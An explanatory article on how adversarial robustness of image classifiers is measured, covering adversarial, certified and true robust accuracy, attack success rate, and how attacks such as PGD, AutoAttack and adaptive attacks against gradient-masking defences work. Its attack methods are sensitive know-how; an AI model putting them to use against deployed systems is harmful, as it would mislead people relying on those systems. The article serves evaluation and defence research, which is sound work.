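# Measuring machine learning models under adversarial attack: adversarial accuracy, attack success rate and certified accuracy

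## What is attacked, within what limits, and what the metrics estimate

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. The altered inputs, known as adversarial examples, often look unchanged to a person. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph of a cat "dog" after someone adds a faint pattern of noise. Researchers report robustness using several different percentages. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly both before and after a given set of attacks. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach their goal. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a mathematical proof shows that no attack of a stated kind can change the answer. All of these depend on what the attacker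 may do to the input. Researchers worked out most of the definitions on image classifiers.

### Scores and margins

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns one number for each class. These numbers are the logits, and the model's answer is the class with the largest one. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "frog". The answer is "cat", and the margin, the lead of the right class over its best rival, is 4.1 − 3.6 = 0.5. With y for the right class and f_j(x) for the logit of class j:

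margin(x) = f_y(x) − (largest f_j(x) among the classes j other than y)

The margin is positive when the answer is correct and negative when it is wrong, so an attacker who wants any wrong answer has to push it below zero. The margin's size on the unaltered image is a poor measure of how hard that is, because the scale of logits is arbitrary. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing any answer. The attack's success depends on how far the allowed alterations can lower the margin.

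### The perturbation set

Some limit is necessary. An attacker with a free hand could swap the cat for a photograph of a dog, and then "dog" would be the right answer. So every evaluation fixes a perturbation set, the collection of all altered versions of an input that count as fair. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the description of a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, use limits small enough that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the set. The usual choice is a ball around the original input:

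S(x) = all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the budget and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Budgets such as 8/255 are written as fractions of 255 because computers store each colour value in an image as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually receive that number divided by 255. An L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker move every value up or down by as much as 8 steps, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once.

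On CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses limits of 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. Unlike the L∞ limit, the L2 limit is shared across the whole image. An attacker can use all of it on one colour value, moving that value by half the scale (127 steps), or spread it evenly over the image, moving each value by only about two steps.

These balls are a convenient substitute for the changes a real attacker might make. A slightly rotated picture usually lies far outside them, even though people would still see it as the same picture. Croce and colleagues accept this and describe robustness to changes that are small in these norms as necessary but not sufficient.

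### Two accuracies, one of them out of reach

Write F(x) for the model's answer and take N test inputs x₁, …, x_N with correct labels y₁, …, y_N. Then:

clean accuracy = (number of i with F(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

true robust accuracy = (number of i with F(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in S(xᵢ)) / N

An input counts towards true robust accuracy when its smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set is positive. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that only the sign of that minimum matters.

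Clean accuracy takes one run of the model per input. True robust accuracy can't be computed by trying every point, because even if pixel values must stay whole numbers, 17 options for each of 3,072 values give a count of images with 3,780 digits. The size of the set alone doesn't make the problem hard, since a one-line formula gives the smallest margin for a purely linear classifier over a set just as large. The difficulty comes from the nonlinearity that makes neural networks useful. Many networks get it from the ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With ReLUs, the exact computation is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

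The proof builds logic puzzles out of ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, started from 3-SAT, a problem known to be hard: given many clauses such as "A or B or not C", can some choice of true and false for the letters make every clause true? Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or B or C", the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 0 when all three letters are false and 1 otherwise. Writing 1 − c in place of c takes care of a "not". A network can compute this for each of k clauses and add up the results, and the sum reaches k exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 would spoil the match, so the construction needs a guard. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a) − 0.5, which is zero only at a = 0 and a = 1. A fast method for deciding which outputs a ReLU network can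 reach would thus solve 3-SAT fast as well. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof and repaired them. They also showed that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough for the hardness.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a construction that is closer to the robustness question. It turns a puzzle with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer. When each input value can range from 0 to 1, the network's largest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the fewest clauses that any choice leaves false. This input region is an L∞ ball with budget 0.5 around the point where every value is 0.5. If the output is used as the logit of the wrong class, and the right class has a constant logit slightly below m/3, the classifier is robust on this ball exactly when the puzzle has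 no solution.

All of this concerns worst cases. Soltanalian shows that adding a little random noise to the weights does not make every such network easy to check, but explicitly leaves open whether the networks people train in practice are usually hard to check.

Fixing each ReLU as either active or inactive makes the network linear and therefore easy to check, but a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such cases. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each. These are small by modern standards, yet each has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. Good programs skip nearly all of them, but Kaulen and colleagues report that programs often still can't solve hard instances with a reasonable amount of computing.

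### Searching for a failure, proving there is none

The exact number takes too much computation to find, so evaluators use attacks and verifiers to bound it. An attack searches the perturbation set for a point that the model gets wrong. If it finds one, the input is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once on that point. If it finds none, the input may be robust or the search may have been too weak. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no such point exists. A proof establishes that the input is robust, but a failed proof may only mean that the verifier's method was too crude.

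Deciding whether some point in the set breaks the model is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and a "yes" answer always has short, checkable evidence. Deciding whether the model holds at every point is coNP-complete, as Bollig explains and as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) confirms even for networks only four units wide. Complexity theorists expect that "yes" answers to coNP-complete questions have no short evidence in general. The running times in Katz and colleagues give a sense of the difficulty. On one of the collision-avoidance networks, their program took 24 seconds to find a failure near one input at an L∞ budget of 0.05. Proving that another input had no failure took 6 seconds at a budget of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

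### One thousand test inputs

One invented example illustrates all the metrics. A model classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. Of those 900, attacks succeed on 300, a verifier certifies 500, and the remaining 100 are undecided, with neither a successful attack nor a proof of robustness.

| Group of inputs | Number | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | True robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
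|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 100 | no | no | no | no |
| Correct, then broken by an attack | 300 | yes | no | no | no |
| Correct, undecided | 100 | yes | yes | unknown | no |
| Correct and certified | 500 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Score** | **1,000** | **90%** | **60%** | **50% to 60%** | **50%** |

The order of the scores follows from which inputs each metric counts. Every certified input is robust, because a sound verifier never certifies an input that some allowed alteration would break. Every robust input survives the attacks, because the attacks only try points in the perturbation set and the model is right on all of them. Every input in the adversarial accuracy was correct to begin with, by definition. Each group therefore lies inside the next, and dividing by 1,000 gives

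certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

or, here, 50% ≤ unknown ≤ 60% ≤ 90%.

The gap of 10 percentage points comes from the 100 undecided inputs. If a stronger attack breaks 40 of them, the upper end drops to 56%, and if a better verifier certifies another 30, the lower end rises to 53%. Both changes reflect what the evaluator has learned, since the model and its true robust accuracy stay the same. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes this limit on the upper end, saying that a more powerful attack may exist that nobody has discovered yet.

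Croce and colleagues observe that certified lower bounds are often well below the true robust accuracy, especially for models not trained for certification, and that the bounds from attacks are typically much tighter. For such a model, the true robust accuracy is probably nearer the top of the interval, so there is no reason to estimate it as the midpoint, 55%.

### When the order fails

The chain holds only if all the numbers are for the same inputs, model and perturbation set, the verifier is sound, and inputs the model misclassifies before any attack count as failures. Published figures do not always meet these conditions, so a "certified" score can exceed an adversarial one even if nobody has made a mistake.

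*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) notes that Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, handles only the L∞ and L1 norms (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes), because balls in those norms have flat faces. An evaluator might easily end up with a certificate in one norm and an attack in another. For example, a two-class model might have a margin equal to the sum of all 3,072 pixel values minus a constant, and that margin might be 50 on a mid-grey image. Under the L2 budget of 0.5, the strongest attack lowers every value equally and reduces the margin by √3,072 × 0.5, or about 27.7. The margin stays positive and the certificate is valid. Under the L∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can lower every value by 8 steps, which reduces the margin by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96.4, and the model fails. The result is reversed for a model whose margin depends on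 a single pixel value. If that margin is 0.1, the model withstands the L∞ attack, which can reduce it by only 0.031, but fails under the L2 attack, which can reduce it by 0.5.

In the running example, if a verifier certifies 650 inputs in L2 and the model still classifies 600 correctly under L∞ attacks, certified accuracy is 65% and adversarial accuracy is 60%. Both figures are correct, but they apply to different perturbation sets, so the 65% is not a lower bound on robustness in L∞.

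Even when the perturbation sets differ, certified accuracy cannot exceed adversarial accuracy if the certified set contains the attacked one. For example, a proof at 8/255 also covers attacks at 2/255 in the same norm. There is no such guarantee when the proof is at 2/255 and the attack is at 8/255. This comparison is easy to make by mistake, because Kaulen and colleagues plot certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while the RobustBench figures for the same images are at 8/255. When the norms differ, the sizes must be converted. An L∞ change of 8/255 to 3,072 values has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so an L2 certificate would need at least that radius to be sure of covering it.

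Violations of the other conditions are harder to notice. Because proofs are slow, an evaluator may run the verifier on only 100 of the 1,000 inputs. If it certifies 70 of them and those 100 happen to be easier than the rest, the reported 70% is too high for the full set. The certified model may also differ from the attacked one. Randomized smoothing, for example, takes a vote over a network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, and its certificate applies to the vote, not to the network alone. The verifier's code can also make it unsound, because a proof that is valid for exact numbers may not hold after the computer rounds them. Katz and colleagues left a check in precise arithmetic for future work. A quick way to catch some of these faults is to attack the certified inputs. If an attack succeeds on an input that was certified for the same model and perturbation set, the evaluation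 contains an error.

How to treat clean errors depends on the definition of an adversarial example. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish definitions that require the model's answer to change from definitions that require it to be wrong. The two nearly coincide for a highly accurate model and small alterations, but they differ on the 100 inputs that our model already gets wrong. Suppose the attacks fail to change the wrong answer on 40 of them. An evaluator who counts unchanged answers will report 640, or 64%, although the adversarial accuracy is 60%. The local robustness that Katz and colleagues verify also requires only that the label stay the same. By that standard, a model that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly robust, although its clean accuracy on ten equally common classes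 is 10%.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) object in *RobustBlack* that counting clean errors as failures makes the score reflect a model's ordinary accuracy as much as its resistance to attack. The attacks caused 300 of the 400 failures behind our 60%. Dividing the 600 survivors by the 900 inputs that the model classified correctly before the attacks gives 66.7%. This is a reasonable measure of resistance, but it does not belong in the chain, where the other figures are shares of all 1,000 inputs.

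## Adversarial accuracy and how it depends on the attack

Adversarial accuracy depends on which attacks the evaluator runs. Call them a₁, …, a_K, and write a_k(x) for the altered input that attack a_k produces from x. Then:

adversarial accuracy = (number of i with F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and F(a_k(xᵢ)) = yᵢ for every attack a_k) / N

Adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because it is computed from the points the attacks found, not the whole perturbation set. Adding another attack can lower the figure but never raise it. Among valid figures for the same model, inputs and perturbation set, the lowest is closest to the true robust accuracy.

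The bound can be very tight. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a classifier of handwritten digits at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Its developers had reported an adversarial accuracy of 96.38%, which stronger attacks reduced to 93.96%. The model's robust accuracy had also been proven to be at least 93.32%, so the true value lies in a range 0.64 percentage points wide.

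Accuracy under a single attack can be a very loose upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran several attacks on a CIFAR-10 model that adds random noise during its computation. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 79.7% under one attack and 23.5% under another.

### Which inputs count

Some evaluators, such as Dong and colleagues, use a slightly different formula that considers only the model's answer after the attack, whatever it answered before. The two formulas can disagree because an attack sometimes corrects an error. For example, if a model mistakes a dog for a cat, an attack that doesn't use the correct label and only pushes the model away from its current answer may change "cat" to "dog". The image then counts as correct under the second formula, even though the model originally got it wrong.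 Attacking only the inputs that the model classifies correctly, and counting the others as failures, avoids this.

Software toolkits use the names inconsistently. The *Evaluation Metrics* page for HEART, a toolkit for testing models, uses "robust" accuracy for attacks on all samples and "adversarial" accuracy for attacks on only the samples the model first got right. HEART's source code (2024) calculates adversarial accuracy by dividing by the number of initially correct samples. The *Metrics* guide for Holistic AI's toolkit gives the same formula for adversarial accuracy, but if the user supplies no true labels, the toolkit's code returns the share of predictions that the attack didn't change, whether or not they were correct.

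In the running example, the model gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right and 600 of those survive. Suppose the evaluator also attacks the 100 initial errors. The attack repairs 10 of them, leaves 40 answers unchanged and turns the other 50 into different wrong answers. One run then yields four scores:

| What the evaluator counts | Who uses it | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before and after, out of all inputs | The definition above | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
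| Right after the attack, out of all inputs | Dong and colleagues; HEART ("robust") | 610 / 1,000 | 61% |
| Same answer before and after, out of all inputs | Holistic AI, without labels | 640 / 1,000 | 64% |
| Right before and after, out of inputs right before | HEART ("adversarial"); Holistic AI, with labels | 600 / 900 | 66.7% |

HEART's documentation suggests subtracting either of its two scores from clean accuracy to see how much the attack reduced accuracy. This works for the 61%, but the 66.7% is a share of a different total from the one used for clean accuracy. If the attack failed on every input, that score would be 100%, and subtracting it from a clean accuracy of 90% would give a loss of minus 10 points.

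### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on image classifiers use gradients. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and alters the image to increase it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. An attacker with full access to the model (a white-box attacker) can compute this gradient much as developers compute gradients with respect to the weights when they train a network.

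Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in small steps. For an L∞ budget, each step is

x_new = P(x + η · sign(∇L(x)))

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss, sign keeps only its direction (up or down) for each pixel value, and η is the step size. P is the projection, which moves any point that has left the perturbation set back to the nearest point inside it. In L∞ this means clipping each value to its allowed range. In L2 it means shrinking the whole alteration when it has become too long.

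An invented model with only two pixel values, p and q, shows the procedure. The values start at 120 and 60, the budget is 8 and the step size is 3. The margin is

2 − 0.2 × (p − 120) + 0.1 × (q − 60)

and the loss is minus the margin. The gradient tells the attacker to raise p and lower q. The first step gives 123 and 57, with a margin of 1.1. The second gives 126 and 54, with a margin of 0.2. The third would give 129 and 51, but the limits are 128 and 52, so the projection moves both values back by one. The margin there is −0.4, and the model gives the wrong answer.

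Because this margin has the same slope everywhere, a single step of size 8, which is the fast gradient sign method, would have reached the same point. In a real network the slope changes along the way, so PGD recomputes it at each step. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that the one-step method was not designed as a strong test of robustness. They recommend running PGD for enough steps that doubling the number would not make the attack more successful, which at 8/255 generally takes fewer than 1,000 steps. They also suggest trying several random starting points within the perturbation set, because PGD can get stuck at a local maximum.

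An attack's strength also depends on its step size. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. On 43 models, Auto-PGD reduced average adversarial accuracy to 48.53%, compared with 50.47% for the most successful fixed-step version with the same loss.

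### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

PGD depends on a useful gradient, and some models don't have one. In gradient masking, a model's gradients stall an attack or steer it in the wrong direction, even though adversarial examples still exist.

The scale of the logits alone can cause masking. PGD commonly uses the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model assigns to the right class. The model computes its probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For the photograph with logits of 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "frog", the probability of "cat" is about 61%. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves the model's answers the same on every image, but the probability of "dog" drops to about 10⁻²¹⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, the gradient becomes zero at every pixel, and PGD never leaves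 its starting point. The model therefore appears robust, even though it is as easy to fool as before.

Croce and Hein found a real case of this in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced that only to 79.67%. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD gave a much more accurate result. Their more general remedy is the difference of logits ratio, a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. It divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits and reverses the sign. For the cat photograph, this gives −0.5 / 3.8, or about −0.13, and multiplying the logits by 1,000 doesn't change that value. An attack using a version of this loss reduced the Atzmon model's accuracy to 41.16%.

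Many defences mask gradients through their design. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls gradients shattered when a defence makes them incorrect or nonexistent. Rounding pixel values before they reach the network shatters gradients, because the rounded value stays constant as the original value changes, then jumps. Carlini and colleagues describe how an attacker can get around such a step by running the defence normally to compute the model's answer, but computing the gradient as if the step returned its input unchanged. This approximation works when the step changes the image only slightly. If a defence randomizes the computation, the gradient differs from run to run, and the attacker can average it over many runs. Defences that pass an image through a network repeatedly act like extremely deep networks, in which gradients can shrink to nothing or explode. An attacker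 can also avoid using the defended model's gradients by building adversarial examples on a similar, undefended network and trying them on the target, since such examples often work on both.

Attacks tailored in this way to a particular defence are called adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues consider them the most important part of any evaluation, because existing attacks have been tuned only against existing defences. They assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and see very little value in results against an attacker who doesn't.

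One way to detect gradient masking is to compare attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't. A white-box attacker has more information than a black-box attacker, so the white-box attack should lower accuracy more. If it lowers accuracy less, something is probably wrong with the gradients. In Croce and Hein's tests of a model by Pang and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 93.52%, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 89.48%, while a random search attack reduced it to 35.82%. Auto-PGD with the logit ratio loss reduced it to zero.

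The comparison can fail when the model is randomized, because gradient-free attacks rely on the model's outputs and noise makes those outputs unreliable. Dong and colleagues give this explanation for their noisy model's 79.7% accuracy against an attack that estimates gradients by querying the model. The model's accuracy was 23.5% against a white-box attack that averaged over the noise.

### AutoAttack and the worst case for each input

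Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of Auto-PGD. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a logit ratio loss and targets up to nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest alteration to the input that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times. All settings are fixed in advance, so the evaluator doesn't have to tune them. An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

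This last rule can change the score considerably. In the running example, suppose the 300 broken inputs come from two attacks that each break 200 inputs, with 100 in common. Either attack alone leaves 700 of the 1,000 inputs correct, or 70%. Together they break 200 + 200 − 100 = 300 and leave 600, or 60%. The combined score can't be calculated from the two separate scores because it also depends on the overlap. It would be 70% if both attacks broke the same 200 inputs, and 50% if they had none in common. The evaluator therefore has to record which inputs each attack broke.

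Carlini and colleagues recommend per-example reporting, which takes the worst result for each input and then averages over the inputs. Averaging each attack's results first and then quoting the strongest attack gives an equal or higher accuracy. It also invites unhelpful comparisons, in which model A does better against one attack and model B against another. SecML-Torch, a library for attacking models, has separate functions in its `secmlt.metrics` package for the success rate of a single attack and the worst case over several.

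As Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result. For one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests, the best attack lowered accuracy to 59.54%, and all four together lowered it to 59.53%. But the strongest attack isn't the same for every model, and the evaluator can't know it in advance. On a model by Xiao and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB did not lower accuracy, the two gradient attacks lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%, Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%, and all four together lowered it to 18.50%. Across all the deterministic models, the logit-ratio attack was the most dependable of the four. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, whereas the cross-entropy attack was once 89 points behind.

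### Published figures before and after re-evaluation

Independent tests have repeatedly lowered the accuracy figures that developers published for their defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and got around seven of them using techniques designed for shattered, random and vanishing gradients.

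Two years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. The result was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13. In the one exception it was 0.03 points higher. Four of their CIFAR-10 models, all at an L∞ budget of 8/255, show how unevenly the corrections fell:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Published adversarial accuracy | AutoAttack |
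|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% |

Some published figures in Croce and Hein's comparison cover only part of the test set, but that can hardly explain a drop of 40 points. The model with the best published figure fell to third place, well behind the 2018 model it had seemed to beat by 20 points. Madry and colleagues had used adversarial training, which means training a network on images that PGD has altered. Most models that held up in Croce and Hein's tests used a variation of this method. Randomized defences did worse. One model by Yang and colleagues fell from 52.8% to 26.3% when the attack averaged its gradients over 20 runs.

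By 2020 many developers were writing adaptive attacks against their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published defences they examined, although the developers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy was enough for all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

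The evidence supports both this view and that of Croce and Hein, though the two seem to contradict each other. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because even developers who followed the published guidelines were getting evaluations wrong, and they wanted a test that needs no expertise. They present it as a minimum test for new defences and explicitly not as the ultimate attack. An automatic test would have caught most of the inflated figures in the 49 models. But when a new defence has an unusual component, a good AutoAttack score mostly shows that the defence resists four attacks designed before it existed. Someone still has to look for another attack that breaks it, and few people did. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that there was one re-evaluation paper for every ten papers proposing defences.

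### Accuracy at every budget

All these figures are for one budget, and 8/255 has no special significance. An alternative is to ask, for each input, how small an alteration is enough to break it. Let

r(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ for which F(x′) is wrong

with r(x) = 0 if the model is wrong from the start. An input survives a budget of ε exactly when its r(x) is larger than ε, so

accuracy at budget ε = share of test inputs with r(x) > ε

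Plotting adversarial accuracy against ε gives a robustness curve. It starts at clean accuracy and can only fall as ε grows, while the attack success rate rises.

Suppose the smallest successful alterations to ten images, in steps of 1/255, are 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12, 14, 20 and 30. Clean accuracy is 90%, because only the first image is misclassified without any alteration. Seven images are still classified correctly at a budget of 4, five at 8 and two at 16. The median is 8, the middle of the range of budgets (from 7 to just under 9) at which accuracy is 50%. The mean is 10.2. If the last image's number were 130 instead of 30, the mean would rise to 20.2, but the median and the accuracy at 8 would stay the same.

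With the exact r(x), the curve shows true robust accuracy. A real attack may not find the smallest successful alteration, so its distances can be too large and its curve too high. Attacks that search for the smallest alteration give the whole curve in one run. Fixed-budget attacks like PGD need several runs per input, and Dong and colleagues used binary search to narrow down the smallest successful budget.

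Their results for two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, one trained with PGD and the other with TRADES, a related method, show that the ranking can change with the budget. With no attack, the PGD-trained model is ahead, 87.3% to 84.9%. Against an iterative gradient attack with a budget of 8/255, TRADES leads by 56.8% to 48.3%. TRADES is still ahead at 0.05, but the PGD-trained model leads again at 0.15, so the accuracy curves cross twice. The medians for the same attack, 0.037 for TRADES and 0.030 for the PGD-trained model, match the ranking at 8/255 but don't show either crossing.

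Two models' curves can cross when the smallest changes that cause errors are distributed differently across the images. For example, a second model might get only eight of the ten images above right, but fail on those eight only when they are changed by at least 10 steps. At a budget of 8, the second model scores 80% and the first 50%, but at a budget of 10, the second scores 0% and the first 40%. Which model is more robust therefore depends on how large the attacks will be.

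Medians, like accuracies, depend on the attack. For Dong and colleagues' noisy model, the median was 0.018 under the white-box attack and 0.293 under the query-based attack, about sixteen times as large.

Toolkits also offer averages of these distances, called "empirical robustness". In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* module, this is the average smallest alteration that a chosen attack needs. Holistic AI's version divides the size of each alteration by the size of the original input and averages only over the inputs whose answer changed. According to its guide, higher values mean greater robustness, yet the function returns 0, the lowest possible score, if the attack changes none of the model's answers.

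Very large budgets are useful for checking the attack itself. Carlini and colleagues point out that at an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image plain grey. The model gives that grey image one answer, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, and accuracy must fall to zero unless the model gives the same answer to everything. If an evaluation reports 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, the attack has missed at least 30% of the inputs, and its results at 8/255 can't be trusted either. Results are also untrustworthy if accuracy rises anywhere as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every alteration that a smaller one does.

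An attack can pass these checks and still be weak at small budgets, where adversarial examples are harder to find. Carlini and colleagues say their whole checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation.

### Attack software and the public leaderboard

Even a well-designed attack can fail because of its code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports on AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each attack had the same limit on model computations. For each network, AttackBench takes the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each perturbation budget and joins these points into a curve. An attack's score depends on how closely its own curve follows this one, and 100% means the two are identical.

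Auto-PGD was among the few attacks that did consistently well, but its score on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% in the AdvLib library and only 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. An evaluator who used the weaker version would overestimate a model's robustness and could still truthfully report having used Auto-PGD. Some other implementations crashed under certain conditions. The scores are also limited because the reference curve contains only what the tested attacks found. If all of them miss the same adversarial examples, an attack can still get a perfect score.

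The RobustBench leaderboard reduces such differences by testing every model with AutoAttack. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For each defence, the leaderboard lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, which is the most reliable estimate available. The best known accuracy can be lower if an adaptive attack breaks inputs that AutoAttack missed.

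## Attack success rate for classifiers and its relation to accuracy

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that reach their goal. Its value depends on what the evaluator counts as an attempt and as reaching the goal. In the running example, the model classifies 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly before the attack, and attacks break 300 of those 900. Depending on the definition, the ASR is 30%, 33.3%, 36% or 40%.

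### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand. With A(x) for the altered input and t for the chosen class:

untargeted success: F(A(x)) ≠ y

targeted success: F(A(x)) = t, where t is not the right class y

If the attacker wants a photograph of a cat to be classified as "frog" and the model answers "dog", the targeted attack has failed, even though the model is wrong. A model can therefore have a low targeted success rate and no robustness at all. Suppose a model has ten classes and an attacker can push each image into only one of the nine wrong classes. An evaluator who picks targets at random from the wrong classes will succeed on about 11% of images, while an untargeted attack will succeed on all of them. With the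 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the targeted rate would be 0.1%.

A low targeted success rate can also come from a weak attack. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers with randomly chosen targets. The one-step fast gradient sign method succeeded less than 3% of the time at every setting. Its success rate fell as the perturbation budget grew, a sign that the attack was failing. An iterative version of the same method reached high targeted success rates on all the models in only ten steps.

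Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much harder targeted attacks are. For three image collections at four resolutions, they took the most robust model they had and found the mean squared change in pixel values needed for a 90% success rate. Averaged over target classes, targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the change of untargeted ones. For the most difficult target class, they needed 3.0 to 6.5 times as much. Because these figures compare squared changes, the average targeted change was only about 1.5 to 2 times as large in Euclidean length. A budget can easily be too small for most targeted attacks but ample for untargeted ones.

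The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for alterations that are small in L2 norm, can set an even stricter goal by requiring the target class's logit to exceed all others by a given margin. When Su and colleagues required a margin of 40, the success rate on one small network dropped almost to zero, although that network was among the easiest to fool. Logit scales differ between networks, so a margin of 40 is much harder to reach on some than on others.

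Targeted attack success rates are useful when one particular error matters, such as a car's classifier labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but they are weak evidence of general robustness.

### What the successes are divided by

Most definitions for classifiers count only the inputs that the model got right before the attack:

ASR = (number of i with F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and F(A(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ) / (number of i with F(xᵢ) = yᵢ)

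In the example this is 300/900, or 33.3%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use this formula, as do Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. Dong and colleagues use it for untargeted attacks. *SoundBreak* (2026), on attacks against the audio input of multimodal models, gives the usual reason for the formula, which is that the model's ordinary errors would otherwise inflate the rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image recognition, calls the same formula "fooling rate" and traces it to a 2015 paper that called it "error rate". Elsewhere, "error rate" usually means the share of all inputs that a model gets wrong.

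In *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024) divide by all test inputs instead, which gives 300/1,000, or 30%. Djilani and colleagues also divide by all inputs but count every change of answer as a success. If the attack also changes the model's answer on 60 of the 100 initial errors, as before, the rate is 360/1,000, or 36%. The 360 successes include the ten cases in which the attack corrected the model. An evaluator who counts all 100 initial errors as successes gets 400/1,000, or 40%.

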